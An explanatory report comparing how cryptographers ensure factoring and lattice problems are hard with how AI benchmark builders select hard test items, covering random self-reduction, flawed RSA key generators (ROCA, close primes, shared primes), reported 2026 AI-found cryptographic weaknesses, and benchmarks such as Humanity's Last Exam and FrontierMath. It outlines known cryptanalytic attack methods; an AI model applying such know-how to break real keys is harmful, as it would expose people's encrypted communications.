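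For example, the powers of 5 modulo 23 form a group of 22 elements. To find x with 5^x = 3, we can choose r = 9. Since 5⁹ leaves remainder 11, the new element is 3 × 11 = 33, which leaves remainder 10. If the program returns 3 as the exponent for 10, then x = 3 − 9 = −6, which is the same as 16 modulo 22. This is correct, since 5¹⁶ leaves remainder 3.

This procedure is a random self-reduction. The program succeeds after 100 tries on average, and the chance that it fails 459 times in a row is below 1%. The procedure works even if the program always fails on h, because the program never has to solve h itself. A success rate on random draws therefore gives a worst-case guarantee for the whole group, which an AI test score can't provide.

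Random self-reduction shows that the discrete logarithm instances within a single group are about equally hard, but they may all be easy. If the size of the group has only small prime factors, a method that Stephen Pohlig and Martin Hellman published in 1978 solves every instance quickly. Cryptographers therefore still have to choose the group with care.

### What is missing for factoring

RSA has the same property within a single modulus N. RSA encrypts a message m as c = m^e modulo N, where e is public, and the RSA problem is to recover m from c. An attacker whose program works on 1% of messages can choose a random r and compute c × r^e, which is the encryption of m × r. If the program returns m × r, dividing by r modulo N gives m. All messages under one key are therefore about equally hard to recover.

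Nobody knows how to disguise a modulus N by turning it into a random balanced semiprime whose factors reveal the factors of N. Multiplying N by another prime doesn't help, because the product has three prime factors and so doesn't come from the distribution that the program can handle. A method that factored 1% of RSA moduli could leave the other 99% as secure as before, whereas a method that solved 1% of discrete logarithms in a group would solve them all.

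There is also no known reduction from general integers to balanced semiprimes. A program that factored every balanced semiprime quickly might still fail on a product of three large primes, or of two primes of very different lengths. Researchers believe balanced semiprimes are the hardest numbers of their length because of how the known factoring methods work. The RSA problem could also be easier than factoring, since nobody has shown that a program for recovering messages would help to factor N.

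### Random keys from bad generators

Without a reduction that covers every modulus, the security of an RSA key depends on the program that generated it. A few programs have drawn primes from distributions that looked random but produced moduli that weren't hard to factor.

Hanno Böck (2023), in *Fermat Factorization in the Wild*, reported finding RSA keys whose two primes were so close together that Fermat's method factored them almost at once. The keys came from Canon and Fuji Xerox printers, which used a cryptographic module from Rambus. The US standard requires a minimum gap between the two primes, which would have ruled these keys out.

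A more serious flaw, known as ROCA, affected keys that met the conditions on balance and gap. Matúš Nemec and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found it in a library that the chip maker Infineon supplied for smartcards, including Estonian identity cards. To save time, the library generated only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a modulo M),

where M is a product of small primes. For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes and has about 971 bits, which leaves only about 53 bits for k. An attacker can guess information about a and use a technique of Don Coppersmith's to find the rest of the prime. Nemec and colleagues put the worst case for such a key at less than 100 years on one processor core. For a properly generated key of the same length, the formula for the number field sieve gave roughly a trillion GPU-years.

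Keys can also be weak only when compared with other keys. Nadia Heninger and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, scanned the internet and recovered the private keys of 0.5% of the servers that used TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. Many were routers and similar devices that had generated keys before collecting enough randomness, so two devices sometimes drew the same first prime and different second primes. The greatest common divisor of their public numbers is then the shared prime, and finding it doesn't require factoring either number. For example, the greatest common divisor of 5959 and 10,403 is 101. An attacker who had only one of the public numbers might find it as hard to factor as any other of its length, so testing each number alone wouldn't reveal the flaw.

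### Worst-case guarantees for lattices

Lattice problems come closer to a full guarantee. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors, and a typical problem is to find its shortest non-zero vector. Cryptographers turned to lattices partly because a large quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms quickly, and nobody has found a comparably fast quantum method for general lattices. Schemes that should withstand quantum computers are called post-quantum cryptography.

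In 1996 Miklós Ajtai described a random distribution of lattice problems and proved that anyone who could solve typical draws from it could also solve certain approximate problems in every lattice of a related dimension. Oded Regev proved a similar result in 2005 for learning with errors (LWE), in which the solver has to recover n secret numbers from many linear equations, each with a small random error. Regev's reduction requires a quantum computer, but it covers every n-dimensional lattice, while random self-reduction for discrete logarithms covers only one group.

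*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) shows how much can follow from such a theorem. It announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters, which through Regev's reduction would have solved approximate problems in all lattices. The claim lasted only eight days because Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step that Chen couldn't fix (Schneier, 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*).

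The guarantee covers only approximate answers, and the approximation can be very loose. In Chen's paper the approximation factor was about n^4.5, which is more than a trillion when n is 500. At factors this large the problem is probably not NP-hard, so the guarantee is not based on NP-hardness. The reductions also lose so much efficiency that they provide little evidence about the security of keys of practical size, and designers choose key lengths by studying the best known attacks, as they do for RSA.

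The guarantee is also only as good as the worst case it refers to. The main post-quantum standards use module lattices, whose repeating algebraic structure makes keys shorter and faster to use. The corresponding theorems cover the worst case among lattices with that structure, which could be easier than the worst case among all lattices.

### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic reported evidence that the structured case is easier, at least for quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on module lattices. The company showed the results to outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them at the end of the month. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which included several of these cryptographers, published its own statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

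The running time depends on the degree n, which is the size of each structured component, and the rank k, which is the number of components. For a fixed rank, it grows like n^(O(log n)), which is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than exponential. It also rises very quickly with the rank. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve how the running time scales with rank.

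The NIST standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, keep n fixed at 256 and use a larger k for more security. Anthropic's algorithm has an advantage only when n is very large, so it doesn't threaten them at present. CIRG estimated that using it against the smallest version of either standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry could introduce mistakes.

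Anthropic reported no better attack of any kind on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on structured ones. Other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. It also expects researchers to improve the attack on structured lattices, although nobody knows whether the improved attack will work at the sizes people use.

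### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, reports that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a joint statement in which the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

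Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that they were among the companies. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and didn't name the weak algorithms in the statement.

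Outside cryptographers mostly suspect a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of discrete logarithms in groups of points on a curve. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that curves of about 256 bits, including the widely used P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told operators to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but still accepted 3072-bit RSA keys as a temporary measure. Valsorda also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, since the advisory doesn't mention a sudden advance in quantum computing.

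Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the advisory would probably have included them with or without a new attack. This weakens the inference from the list, but there are also reports from unnamed sources. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who heard from a reliable source that P-256 "was broken", which to cryptographers means weaker than its designers intended. On December 7, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarized a New York Times report that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November. Both accounts describe a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, but they may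 come from the same few people.

The size of the weakness is even more speculative. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports a rumour that the security of an N-bit curve has fallen from N/2 bits to N/3. If so, a 256-bit curve would have about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and an attack would take about seven trillion times less computation. Cook roughly estimates that breaking one key would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would have the 128 bits of security expected of a 256-bit one.

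Public research on faster elliptic-curve attacks doesn't explain the disclosures. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in late October, after the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A subexponential growth rate doesn't determine how much computation an attack needs at 256 bits, as Szeider's calculation for SAT shows.

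If the attack computes discrete logarithms on P-256 from public keys alone, random self-reduction means that every key on that curve is vulnerable. This would not follow if the attack also needed many signatures from the same device, a possibility int08h lists among the open questions.

So far there has been little news about factoring. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. That conclusion is too strong, since Google DeepMind's agents had already made 1024-bit keys easier to attack. Hurst's objection applies here too, because the earlier guidance also allowed RSA. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and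 told people to assume that the warning covered both RSA and elliptic curves.

Researchers may also have stopped looking for new attacks. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, and had warned them about integer factorization in particular. The lack of a new attack on 2048-bit keys would be better evidence that they are hard to break if researchers were still using the strongest models to look for one.

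## How AI test sets are made hard

A program that generates RSA keys doesn't have to check whether a number is hard to factor, because the way it chooses the primes ensures that it is. People who build AI test sets rarely have such a procedure, so they need another reason to think an item is difficult.

Some test builders judge difficulty by an item's structure. A puzzle with more pieces, for example, has more possible arrangements. Others go by human effort, such as how long an expert would need. Many try the item on a few models and see whether they fail. These standards often give different results. Multiplying two 30-digit numbers is tedious for a person but instant for a calculator, and every model may be marked wrong on an easy question if the answer key is wrong.

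### Problems written by experts

The most direct approach is to ask experts for hard problems. Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, did this for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it introduced in late 2024. More than seventy mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems at Epoch's invitation, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). *First Proof* (2026) quotes a description saying the problems "take specialists hours to days to solve", so difficulty here means the effort a human needs.

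One of the problem writers explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the main constraint was on the answer, which had to be a single exact number, usually of at least 20 digits, however abstract the question. A model has almost no chance of guessing a number that long, and a computer can mark the response without anyone reading a proof. But a correct number doesn't show how the model reached it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that it isn't obvious how far such sets test mathematical reasoning, however hard the problems are.

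By March 2025, FrontierMath had about 300 problems in three tiers. A fourth tier has 50 more, which Epoch described as short research projects by professors and postdocs. *Scientific American* reported that mathematicians writing problems for this tier at a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025 tested ideas on OpenAI's o4-mini and could earn $7,500 for each problem it failed to solve.

The best models scored about 2% on FrontierMath at first, and GPT-5 had reached 24.8% by September 2025. On Tier 4, the system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) had solved 23 of 48 problems by May 2026. Epoch had suggested that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. It was harder for experts to judge how soon a model would solve a problem than how long it would take a colleague.

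Some newer sets use problems that nobody had solved when the builders chose them. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts 14 in a FrontierMath collection called Open Problems, though some now have solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses questions asked by the mathematician Paul Erdős and selected for their interest and difficulty. Like the problems in Impagliazzo's Pessiland, these come without solutions, so evaluators need a way to recognize a correct one. Each problem in Open Problems has its own checking program, and the Erdős set relies on software that checks formal proofs. The evidence that an open problem is hard is that people have failed to solve it, which is strong evidence for a famous problem but weak for one that few people have tried.

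### Writing against a model

Writers can also test each item on a model and revise it until the model fails. An early example is *Adversarial NLI*, by Yixin Nie and colleagues (2020). NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

Each writer received a passage and one of three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label. If the model chose the right label, the writer tried again. If the model chose a wrong one, other people checked that the writer's label was correct, and only items that passed could go into the test set. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. About 18% of attempts in the first round led the model to a wrong label and passed the check, but only about 8% did in the second, which used a stronger model.

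The three rounds produced test sets of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items. The first-round model, a version of Google's BERT, scores 0% on the first-round set because the set contains only items it got wrong.

In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues turned the method into a public website, Dynabench. It began with four tasks, including answering questions and recognizing hate speech. They planned to use better models and collect new items in each round, so that the test wouldn't saturate as fixed benchmarks do.

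In both projects, a statement counts as difficult if a particular model gets it wrong, and the writer looks for such statements. A writer who notices that the model is bad with numbers will probably write more statements about numbers. The finished set can therefore trigger that weakness far more often than ordinary text does.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled in 2024 and 2025. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how experts wrote the questions and a filter screened them based on whether AI models failed to answer them.

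Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions. Each question needed a short, unambiguous answer that a quick internet search wouldn't find, along with a written solution. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Before a contributor could submit a question, the organizers' software tested it on a selection panel of models. The panel was GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. If a question required the model to supply the answer itself, every model on the panel had to get it wrong.

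Phan and colleagues give two versions of the rule for multiple-choice questions. In the main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. In an appendix, at most one model could be right. If a question has an image and five options, and one of four models answers correctly, their average accuracy is 25%, which is better than the 20% expected from guessing. The question would therefore pass under the appendix's rule but fail under the main text's.

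Questions that passed went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject. The first round of review mainly helped contributors to improve their questions, and in the second the organizers and reviewers chose which to accept. The numbers fell as follows:

| Stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | 70,000 |
| Questions sent to expert review | 13,000 |
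| Candidates after the first round of review | 6,000 |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 |

The organizers also kept a private set, to detect models that do well on the public questions only because their developers trained on them.

Fewer than one attempt in five produced a question that the models failed. Contributors could change a question and try again, so this rate doesn't show what share of the experts' questions the models could answer. The organizers encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as adding more answer options. Some HLE questions were therefore written against a model, like those in Adversarial NLI.

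Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so some questions with wrong answers got through. After the release, the organizers removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search and rewarded people who reported errors. Mathematics makes up 41% of the final set. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice and 14% include an image.

The panel's models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished set. They scored above zero partly because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt. Early models outside the panel scored between 3.0% (Grok 2) and 13.4% (o3-mini, tested only on the questions without images). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) give a score of 25.3% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess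 AI capabilities*.

### Weaker filters

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which US television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. Its filter is much weaker than HLE's. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that the person writing a question saw four responses from OpenAI models and could keep the question if at least one was incorrect. A second person then answered it independently, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched.

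The difference between "at least one wrong" and "all wrong" is large. Suppose that each response to a question has the same chance of being incorrect, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the question passes each filter:

| Chance that each response is incorrect | SimpleQA: at least 1 of 4 wrong | HLE: all 6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 94% | 1.6% |
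| 90% | 99.99% | 53% |

Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual gap is smaller. Even so, SimpleQA's rule lets in many questions that a model usually answers correctly, while HLE's rule removes nearly all of them.

The models on the panel also affect how hard the questions are. Most of the responses came from versions of GPT-4, but towards the end Wei and colleagues replaced one of the four models with the older GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. A weaker model makes more mistakes on easy questions, so more of those questions pass.

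GPT-4o scored 38.2% on the finished set and o1-preview scored 42.7%. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models, which had no part in the filtering, to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, which suggests the questions were hard more generally. However, it declined to answer 35% of them, against 1% for GPT-4o, and it got 44.5% of the questions it did answer right, against 38.0% for GPT-4o.

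A filter can also use a graded score. *EuroExec* (2026), a set of questions about decisions that European executives face, has a checklist of facts that a good answer should include. The builders gave each question to Claude Haiku 4.5 five times and kept it if the responses covered no more than 60% of the checklist on average. Averaging over five attempts reduces the effect of luck. But Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a question that is hard for it may be easy for a larger one.

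### Cutting a hard subset from an existing set

A hard test set can be made by taking an existing one and keeping only the part on which models did badly. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues did this with BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Their subset, BIG-Bench Hard, contains 23 tasks on which the best earlier model had scored below the average human rater. Because they chose whole tasks by comparing models with people, the subset can include many individual questions that models answered correctly.

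The same paper showed how much this kind of difficulty can depend on how people prompt a model. Most of the earlier results came from asking models to answer directly. When Suzgun and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex examples of step-by-step reasoning to imitate, it beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks.

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson for a class with few resources. It scores each response by the share of weighted criteria that the response meets, with deductions for faults such as cultural insensitivity. The hard subset, L2-Bench Hard, contains the 267 tasks on which the top three models all scored below 80%.

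| Model | All 1,000 tasks | The 267 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 73.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.8% | 65.4% |
| Magistral Small | 50.7% | 40.1% |

"Hard" means something much milder here than in HLE. A response that scores 79% has met most of the criteria, and Claude Opus still scores 73.4% on the subset. The tasks are also harder for models that weren't used to select them. All nine models that Edgell and colleagues tested scored between 10 and 14 percentage points lower on the subset than on the full set, and their ranking was the same on both.

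### Puzzles that people can solve

The ARC-AGI series selects for tasks that people can do and models can't. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover.

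For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested puzzles on more than 400 people. It kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. A puzzle could meet this standard even if most people failed it, and the average participant solved only about 60% of the puzzles they tried. The leading models of the time scored in the low single digits.

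If every model gives the "wrong" answer to an HLE question, the question may be very difficult or the answer key may be mistaken, and model failure alone doesn't show which. ARC-AGI-2 also requires human success. A puzzle with a mistaken key is unlikely to pass that test, because two people would have to make the same mistake. This method works only for tasks that ordinary people can attempt, and few of them could check the HLE question about hummingbird tendons.

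The foundation also removed older puzzles that programs in a 2020 competition had solved by brute force, trying very many possible rules. Cryptographers similarly rule out numbers that a known method factors quickly.

### Hard items written by models

Questions written by experts are expensive, and models can write thousands of questions cheaply. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write them. They gave several models outlines of subjects such as medicine and computer science, and asked for fixed numbers of standard and "adversarial" items. The instructions described adversarial items as harder or on edge cases, "but still precise and unambiguous". The models wrote these items without seeing whether another model failed them, so the method is an automated version of asking experts for hard problems.

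Automatic checks then removed items that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer, broke the required format or could not be scored reliably.

| Type of item | Written | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12,620 | 11,597 | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 4,038 | 3,289 | 18.5% |

The checks removed adversarial items more than twice as often as other items. The removal rate also rose with the difficulty level that the writing models assigned to their own items, from 4% at the easiest level to 20% at the hardest. Models that try to write difficult questions seem to write more defective ones.

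The 18.5% removal rate for adversarial items counts sound questions with formatting mistakes as well as ill-posed questions. Two people examined 146 items of both types, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in only five (3.4%). That sample is too small to give a separate rate for adversarial items. The rate of ill-posed adversarial items is probably below 18.5%, but automatic checks also miss some flaws.

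Zheng and colleagues also found that the more often a model's items failed the checks, the less useful its items tended to be overall (correlation −0.62). They measured usefulness by discrimination, which is how strongly success on one item goes with success on the rest. The result fits the idea that many items look hard because they are broken, but it comes from only six models, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong nearly one time in five.

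Most of the surviving items weren't very hard either. On average, the answering models correctly answered more than 80% of the ones that a program could grade.

### Difficulty set by a parameter

A program can also generate puzzles whose difficulty depends on a number that the builder chooses. *ZebraLogic*, by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues (2025), contains 1,000 logic puzzles in which several people live in a row of houses, each with a different pet, drink and so on, and the solver has to work out from clues who has what. A puzzle with N houses and M kinds of attribute has (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is 4 for two of each and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six of each. In the early results, OpenAI's o1 solved nearly all of the smallest puzzles but fewer than half of the largest.

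Generating puzzles with a program is the procedure most similar to drawing semiprimes. The program first draws a solution at random and then finds clues that lead to it, as a key generator draws p and q before multiplying them. The builder knows the answer from the start and can produce as many new puzzles as needed. The program doesn't use a model, so the difficulty doesn't depend on which models existed at the time. If the puzzles become too easy, the builder can make them bigger, as cryptographers do with keys.

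Unlike large semiprimes, large logic puzzles are hard only for some methods. An ordinary constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions, can solve the largest ZebraLogic puzzles very quickly. The number of possible arrangements is not a reliable measure of difficulty. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, which is more than the number of arrangements in any of these puzzles, yet merge sort can sort it with fewer than 100 comparisons. To match semiprimes, a test builder would need puzzles that are hard for every known method, such as large random 3-SAT formulas near the peak of difficulty.

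Some parameters mainly make a task longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the same simple rule gives every move, however many disks there are. If a model made each move correctly with probability 0.999, it would complete the 127 moves for seven disks about 88% of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks only about 36%.

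Generated puzzles can be defective too. Shojaee and colleagues also used a river-crossing puzzle, and critics pointed out that it has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. A program that starts from a solution, as ZebraLogic's does, can't generate an unsolvable puzzle.

Filtering by model failure is much less like the cryptographers' method. The equivalent in factoring would be to run one program on many numbers and keep those it couldn't factor in time. If the program used Fermat's method and stopped after 100 tries, this filter would discard 5959, which the program factors on the third try, and keep 5961, which is divisible by 3.

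## Where the comparison with factoring holds and where it fails

A cryptographer who picks a balanced semiprime and an evaluator who picks a question that models get wrong both want to avoid items that a shortcut can solve. They differ in what they hope to learn, why they expect the item to be hard, how many more items like it they can get, and how they grade the result.

### Purpose, cause, supply and marking

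Cryptographers use factoring programs to test numbers, and they hope that every program will fail on nearly every draw. Even a 1% success rate would be too high, because an attacker could run the program on a large collection of keys and read the messages of one user in a hundred. Evaluators use questions to test a model. If the model answers one question in a hundred, its score is 1%, and they only want that figure to be accurate. Picking the hardest items suits the cryptographer, but it biases an estimate of performance on anything except those items. (An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous even once has a purpose closer to the cryptographer's.)

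Cryptographers also know why their numbers are hard for the known factoring methods, since each condition on p and q blocks one of those methods. A test builder who keeps the questions that models failed knows only that the models failed them. The models may have lacked a fact, misread an image or given a correct answer that was marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, and how they would do on other questions depends on the cause. If six models fail a question about hummingbird anatomy because they lack one fact, they may still do well on other anatomy questions.

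The supply of new semiprimes is practically unlimited. The US standard allows roughly 10³⁰⁵ primes for a 2048-bit key, so nobody can prepare for the particular pair behind a given semiprime. FrontierMath, with about 350 problems, and the public part of Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, are fixed lists, and a developer can train a model on a fixed list deliberately or by accident.

Cryptographers need fewer test items than evaluators do. Weis factored only one number, RSA-896, but that was enough to show how the program would do on others of that length, because the number field sieve takes about the same time on all of them. A model that answers one exam question may fail the next, so an evaluator needs hundreds of questions to get a stable score.

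Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. An AI test usually relies on an answer key that a person wrote and an expert may dispute. This is a problem even when the tasks are simple. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected tasks that most people can do in a minute or two. In an audit, they threw out 115 of 251 groups of prompts because of faults such as ambiguous images, wrong reference answers and rewordings that changed the task. Formal proofs and generated logic puzzles are exceptions, because a program can check the answers.

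### When a hard score is a lower bound

People often reason that a model that can solve very hard problems must also be able to solve ordinary ones. This argument is valid if two assumptions hold. The first, monotone difficulty, is that the model succeeds on easier problems at least as often as on harder ones. The second is that the hard set is harder than the set of problems the model is used on, meaning that for any level of difficulty, the share of problems above that level is at least as large in the hard set as in the other.

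Let H be the score on the hard set and T the typical performance in the use. Sort both collections of items from easiest to hardest and pair them off by rank. By the second assumption, every item in the use has a partner in the hard set that is at least as hard. By the first, the model does at least as well on the item in the use as on its partner. Averaging over all the pairs gives

T ≥ H.

The score on a hard set is then a lower bound on typical performance. If the score is low, the bound is nearly useless. The first invented model in this report scored 0.10 on hard items and 0.88 in use, and knowing only that typical performance is at least 0.10 doesn't help a manager decide whether to use the model. But if the score is 0.97, typical performance must lie between 0.97 and 1.

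The bound weakens gradually if the first assumption fails on some items. Suppose that for a share e of the use, the model does worse on the item than on its harder partner. Those pairs contribute at most e to H, because no item can earn more than full marks. The remaining pairs contribute at least H − e, and on these the model does at least as well in the use. Therefore

T ≥ H − e.

If a model scores 0.97 on the hard set and has unexpected weaknesses on a tenth of its use, the guarantee falls to 0.87. An evaluator can't measure that fraction, e, with the hard set, because the weaknesses are on easier items that the hard set leaves out.

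The number field sieve satisfies the first assumption if we measure difficulty by length. Its running time depends on the size of the number being factored. A factoring record is therefore a true lower bound, since anyone who can factor an 896-bit semiprime with the sieve can factor any shorter composite number in about the same time or less.

Fermat's method can need fewer tries for a long number than for a short one. It factors a 2048-bit number on the first try if the number's two primes differ by 6, but it needs 918 tries for the four-digit number 5961. Someone who tested it only on long numbers with close primes would conclude that it was the best known factoring method.

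Even Fermat's method looks monotone if we measure difficulty by the number of tries it needs. The assumption of monotonicity is therefore meaningful only if the scale of difficulty is independent of the system under test, so scales that researchers build from models' own failures need care. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that much of the apparent agreement between models disappears once the analysis allows for some questions being harder than others. Models therefore largely share an order of difficulty, and results from some models help predict results from others. But this order may differ from the one users expect, because users judge difficulty by human standards.

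### Errors on easy items in 2024

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. It rated the difficulty of each item from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of how often an average person would fail it.

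The models gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose, but they still made mistakes on the easiest items. Every model in Meta's LLaMA family got fewer than 60% of those right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. Errors were almost absent only when GPT-4 answered science questions of low to medium difficulty.

Errors on easy items don't refute monotone difficulty, though many people cite results like these as evidence against it. A model that solves 70% of easy items and 30% of hard ones is unreliable, but its score on the hard items is still a valid lower bound on its score on the easy ones. The bound fails only when the model does worse on the easy items than on the hard ones.

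Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, tested this more directly with pairs of questions in which the harder one required every step of the easier one and at least one more. In one pair, the easier question is how many bedrooms two houses have if each house has three, and the harder question is how many windows those bedrooms have if each bedroom has two. When GPT-4 Turbo answered the harder question correctly, it had a 92.2% chance of answering the easier one correctly, the highest figure among 19 models.

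The remaining 7.8% partly reflects variation from one attempt to the next, so it is not clear evidence against monotone difficulty. A model with a 92% chance of answering each question correctly, easy or hard, would also score 92% on this measure. All 19 models did better on average on the easy questions than on the hard ones in each subject (code, mathematics and following instructions).

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

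In later studies too, success usually falls as difficulty rises within one kind of task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 benchmark items on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science, and then tested 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1. For most demands, higher ratings correlated with less success. The published curves all slope downwards, but they are weak evidence because the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each set of results and anchored it at zero success for extreme demands.

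In *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, every model scored lower on advanced problems than on easy ones. The gaps ranged from 0.006 to 0.181 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only one model's gap was statistically significant under the paper's preferred test. When the gap is only 0.006, a model's score on advanced problems is a tight lower bound on its score on easy ones.

On software tasks, models' success rates decline gradually as the tasks get longer. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that the length of task that leading models complete half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The length they complete 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of that, so by this measure Mythos would still fail one in five tasks that take a person about three hours.

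A model can also score higher on harder problems. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on problems in Swahili rose from 4.5% at low difficulty to 35.7% at medium difficulty. The model had largely stopped working in Swahili on the harder problems, and the paper suggests that it solved more of them by switching to a language it handles better. An evaluator who tested only the medium problems would have overestimated its accuracy on the easy ones by 31 percentage points.

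Human difficulty is a weak guide to models' accuracy even within school mathematics. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 questions from Korea's college entrance exam, with official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. Those error rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in models' average accuracy when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they could reason first. Some of the drop may be because the best model got all but two questions right, which left little variation to explain. But among models with nearly equal scores, one failed the questions that students found hard, while another solved the hardest questions and failed some that students found easy.

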